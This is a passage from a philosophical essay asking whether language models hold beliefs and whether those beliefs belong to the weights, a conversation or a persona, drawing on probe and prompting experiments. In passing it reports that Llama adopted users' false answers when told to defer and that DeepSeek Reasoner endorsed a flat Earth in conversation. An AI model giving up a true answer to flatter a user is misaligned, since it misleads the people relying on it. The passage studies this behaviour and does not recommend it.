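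This doesn't meet the requirements of HOT-3. A thermometer's reading also depends on its internal state, and the inserted state might affect the label directly, without any monitoring. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that only a study of the mechanism could show a separate monitoring process. HOT-3 also requires the system to *update* its beliefs based on what it monitors. The closest evidence comes from their test of Llama on questions that varied in conflict, their term for strong encoding of both the true and false answers. When prompted to defer to the user, Llama adopted the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. It did so in 11% and 7% of cases, respectively, when prompted to trust its own knowledge. Llama may have detected the conflict and used the instruction to resolve it. But giving the instruction more weight could also cause both the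 conflict, by leading the model to consider both answers, and the obedience.

Some philosophers reject a hierarchy of monitors because each monitor would need another, and they may not mind if this half of HOT-3 fails. HOT-3 is an indicator of consciousness, and many accounts of belief don't require metacognition.

### The model, the conversation or the character

If there are beliefs in a language model, they could belong to at least three things. One is the *base model*, the set of weights that all its conversations share. Another is an *instance*, the base model together with the text of one conversation. The third is a *persona*, a character that the model adopts and that may recur in many conversations. A model playing a medieval astronomer may answer that the Sun goes round the Earth, although the same weights give the modern answer when the model isn't playing a part.

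Smolin and Wilder compared the first two candidates. They had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, which shouldn't matter if only the base model had a belief about the case. That instance's other answers also usually predicted a given answer from an instance better than another instance's answers about the same case did. But the other instance's answers still helped predict it, so the instances seem to share part of their view.

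This partly reflects the two timescales on which a model changes, in training and in use. We would naturally attribute a belief about Paris to the base model and a belief about a particular patient to the instance that has reasoned about her. The facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments divide in the same way. A fact from training documents is in the weights and will affect every conversation, whereas a fact from a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it.

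Smolin and Wilder didn't test personas, but their method could be used to do so. If separate instances gave more similar answers when they shared a persona than when they shared only the weights, that would be a reason to say that the persona has its own view. The method could also help interpret the flat-Earth conversations. DeepSeek Reasoner may have adopted the persona of a trusting friend, in which case the claim that the Earth is flat was the persona's, and the base model's state needn't have changed.

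### Different verdicts on one result

Philosophers can agree on what happened in an experiment and disagree about whether it revealed a belief. For example, when Slocum and colleagues put facts in prompts, the model used them in its work, and they looked true on ordinary probes, but the model dropped many of them when challenged.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation of truth inside the model, and judge a candidate by how far it meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probe results count in favour of belief on this account, since the same probes that identify ordinary truths classify the prompted facts as true. But a probe only reads a hidden state, and the condition on use requires the model to rely on that state when it produces its output. To test this, the experimenters would have to alter the state and see whether the oven code changed. Goldstein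 and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, so the probes would be only part of the evidence for them.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed a version of interpretationism on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F, it would be odd for it to abandon that belief as soon as someone told it to use common sense. If it believed that the right temperature was 350°F and wanted to go along with the prompt, both its code and its later reversal would make sense. So the interpretationist has a good reason to deny that the model believed the prompt, whatever the probes show.

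Schwitzgebel, as a superficialist, would also set the probes aside. He says that a language model believes* something, in the sense that leaves out experience, if

- it consistently says so when asked,
- it often says so when this is relevant to something else,
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter, and
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

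The prompted fact largely meets the second and fourth conditions but largely fails the fifth, since an instruction to use common sense isn't new evidence about cakes. A dispositionalist might call this an in-between case of belief, while an interpretationist might say the model is only acting as if it believed the fact.

The kidney disease results would largely satisfy an interpretationist, but not Herrmann and Levinstein, since Smolin and Wilder didn't look for a hidden state that corresponds to z. Whether the results meet Schwitzgebel's conditions depends largely on whether the believer is the base model or an instance of it. If half the variation in a model's answers about a patient depends on which reasoning it happened to write first, the base model's view of her isn't very stable, though an instance's view may be. That figure comes from two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and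 stronger ones might vary less.

Schwitzgebel judged in March 2025 that language models didn't generally meet his conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, couldn't reliably identify the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and sometimes contradicted itself within a single answer. He thought models came much closer on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and that this was all changing fast. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest he was right about the change, since coherence rose with capability in all three of their domains.

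These experiments measured only behaviour and hidden states, so none of them could show that a model meets Schwitzgebel's standard for belief without the asterisk, which requires conscious experience. He expects the distinction to disappear from ordinary speech because people will find the asterisk hard to pronounce and start saying simply that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer. People will then need another word to ask whether the robot experiences anything.
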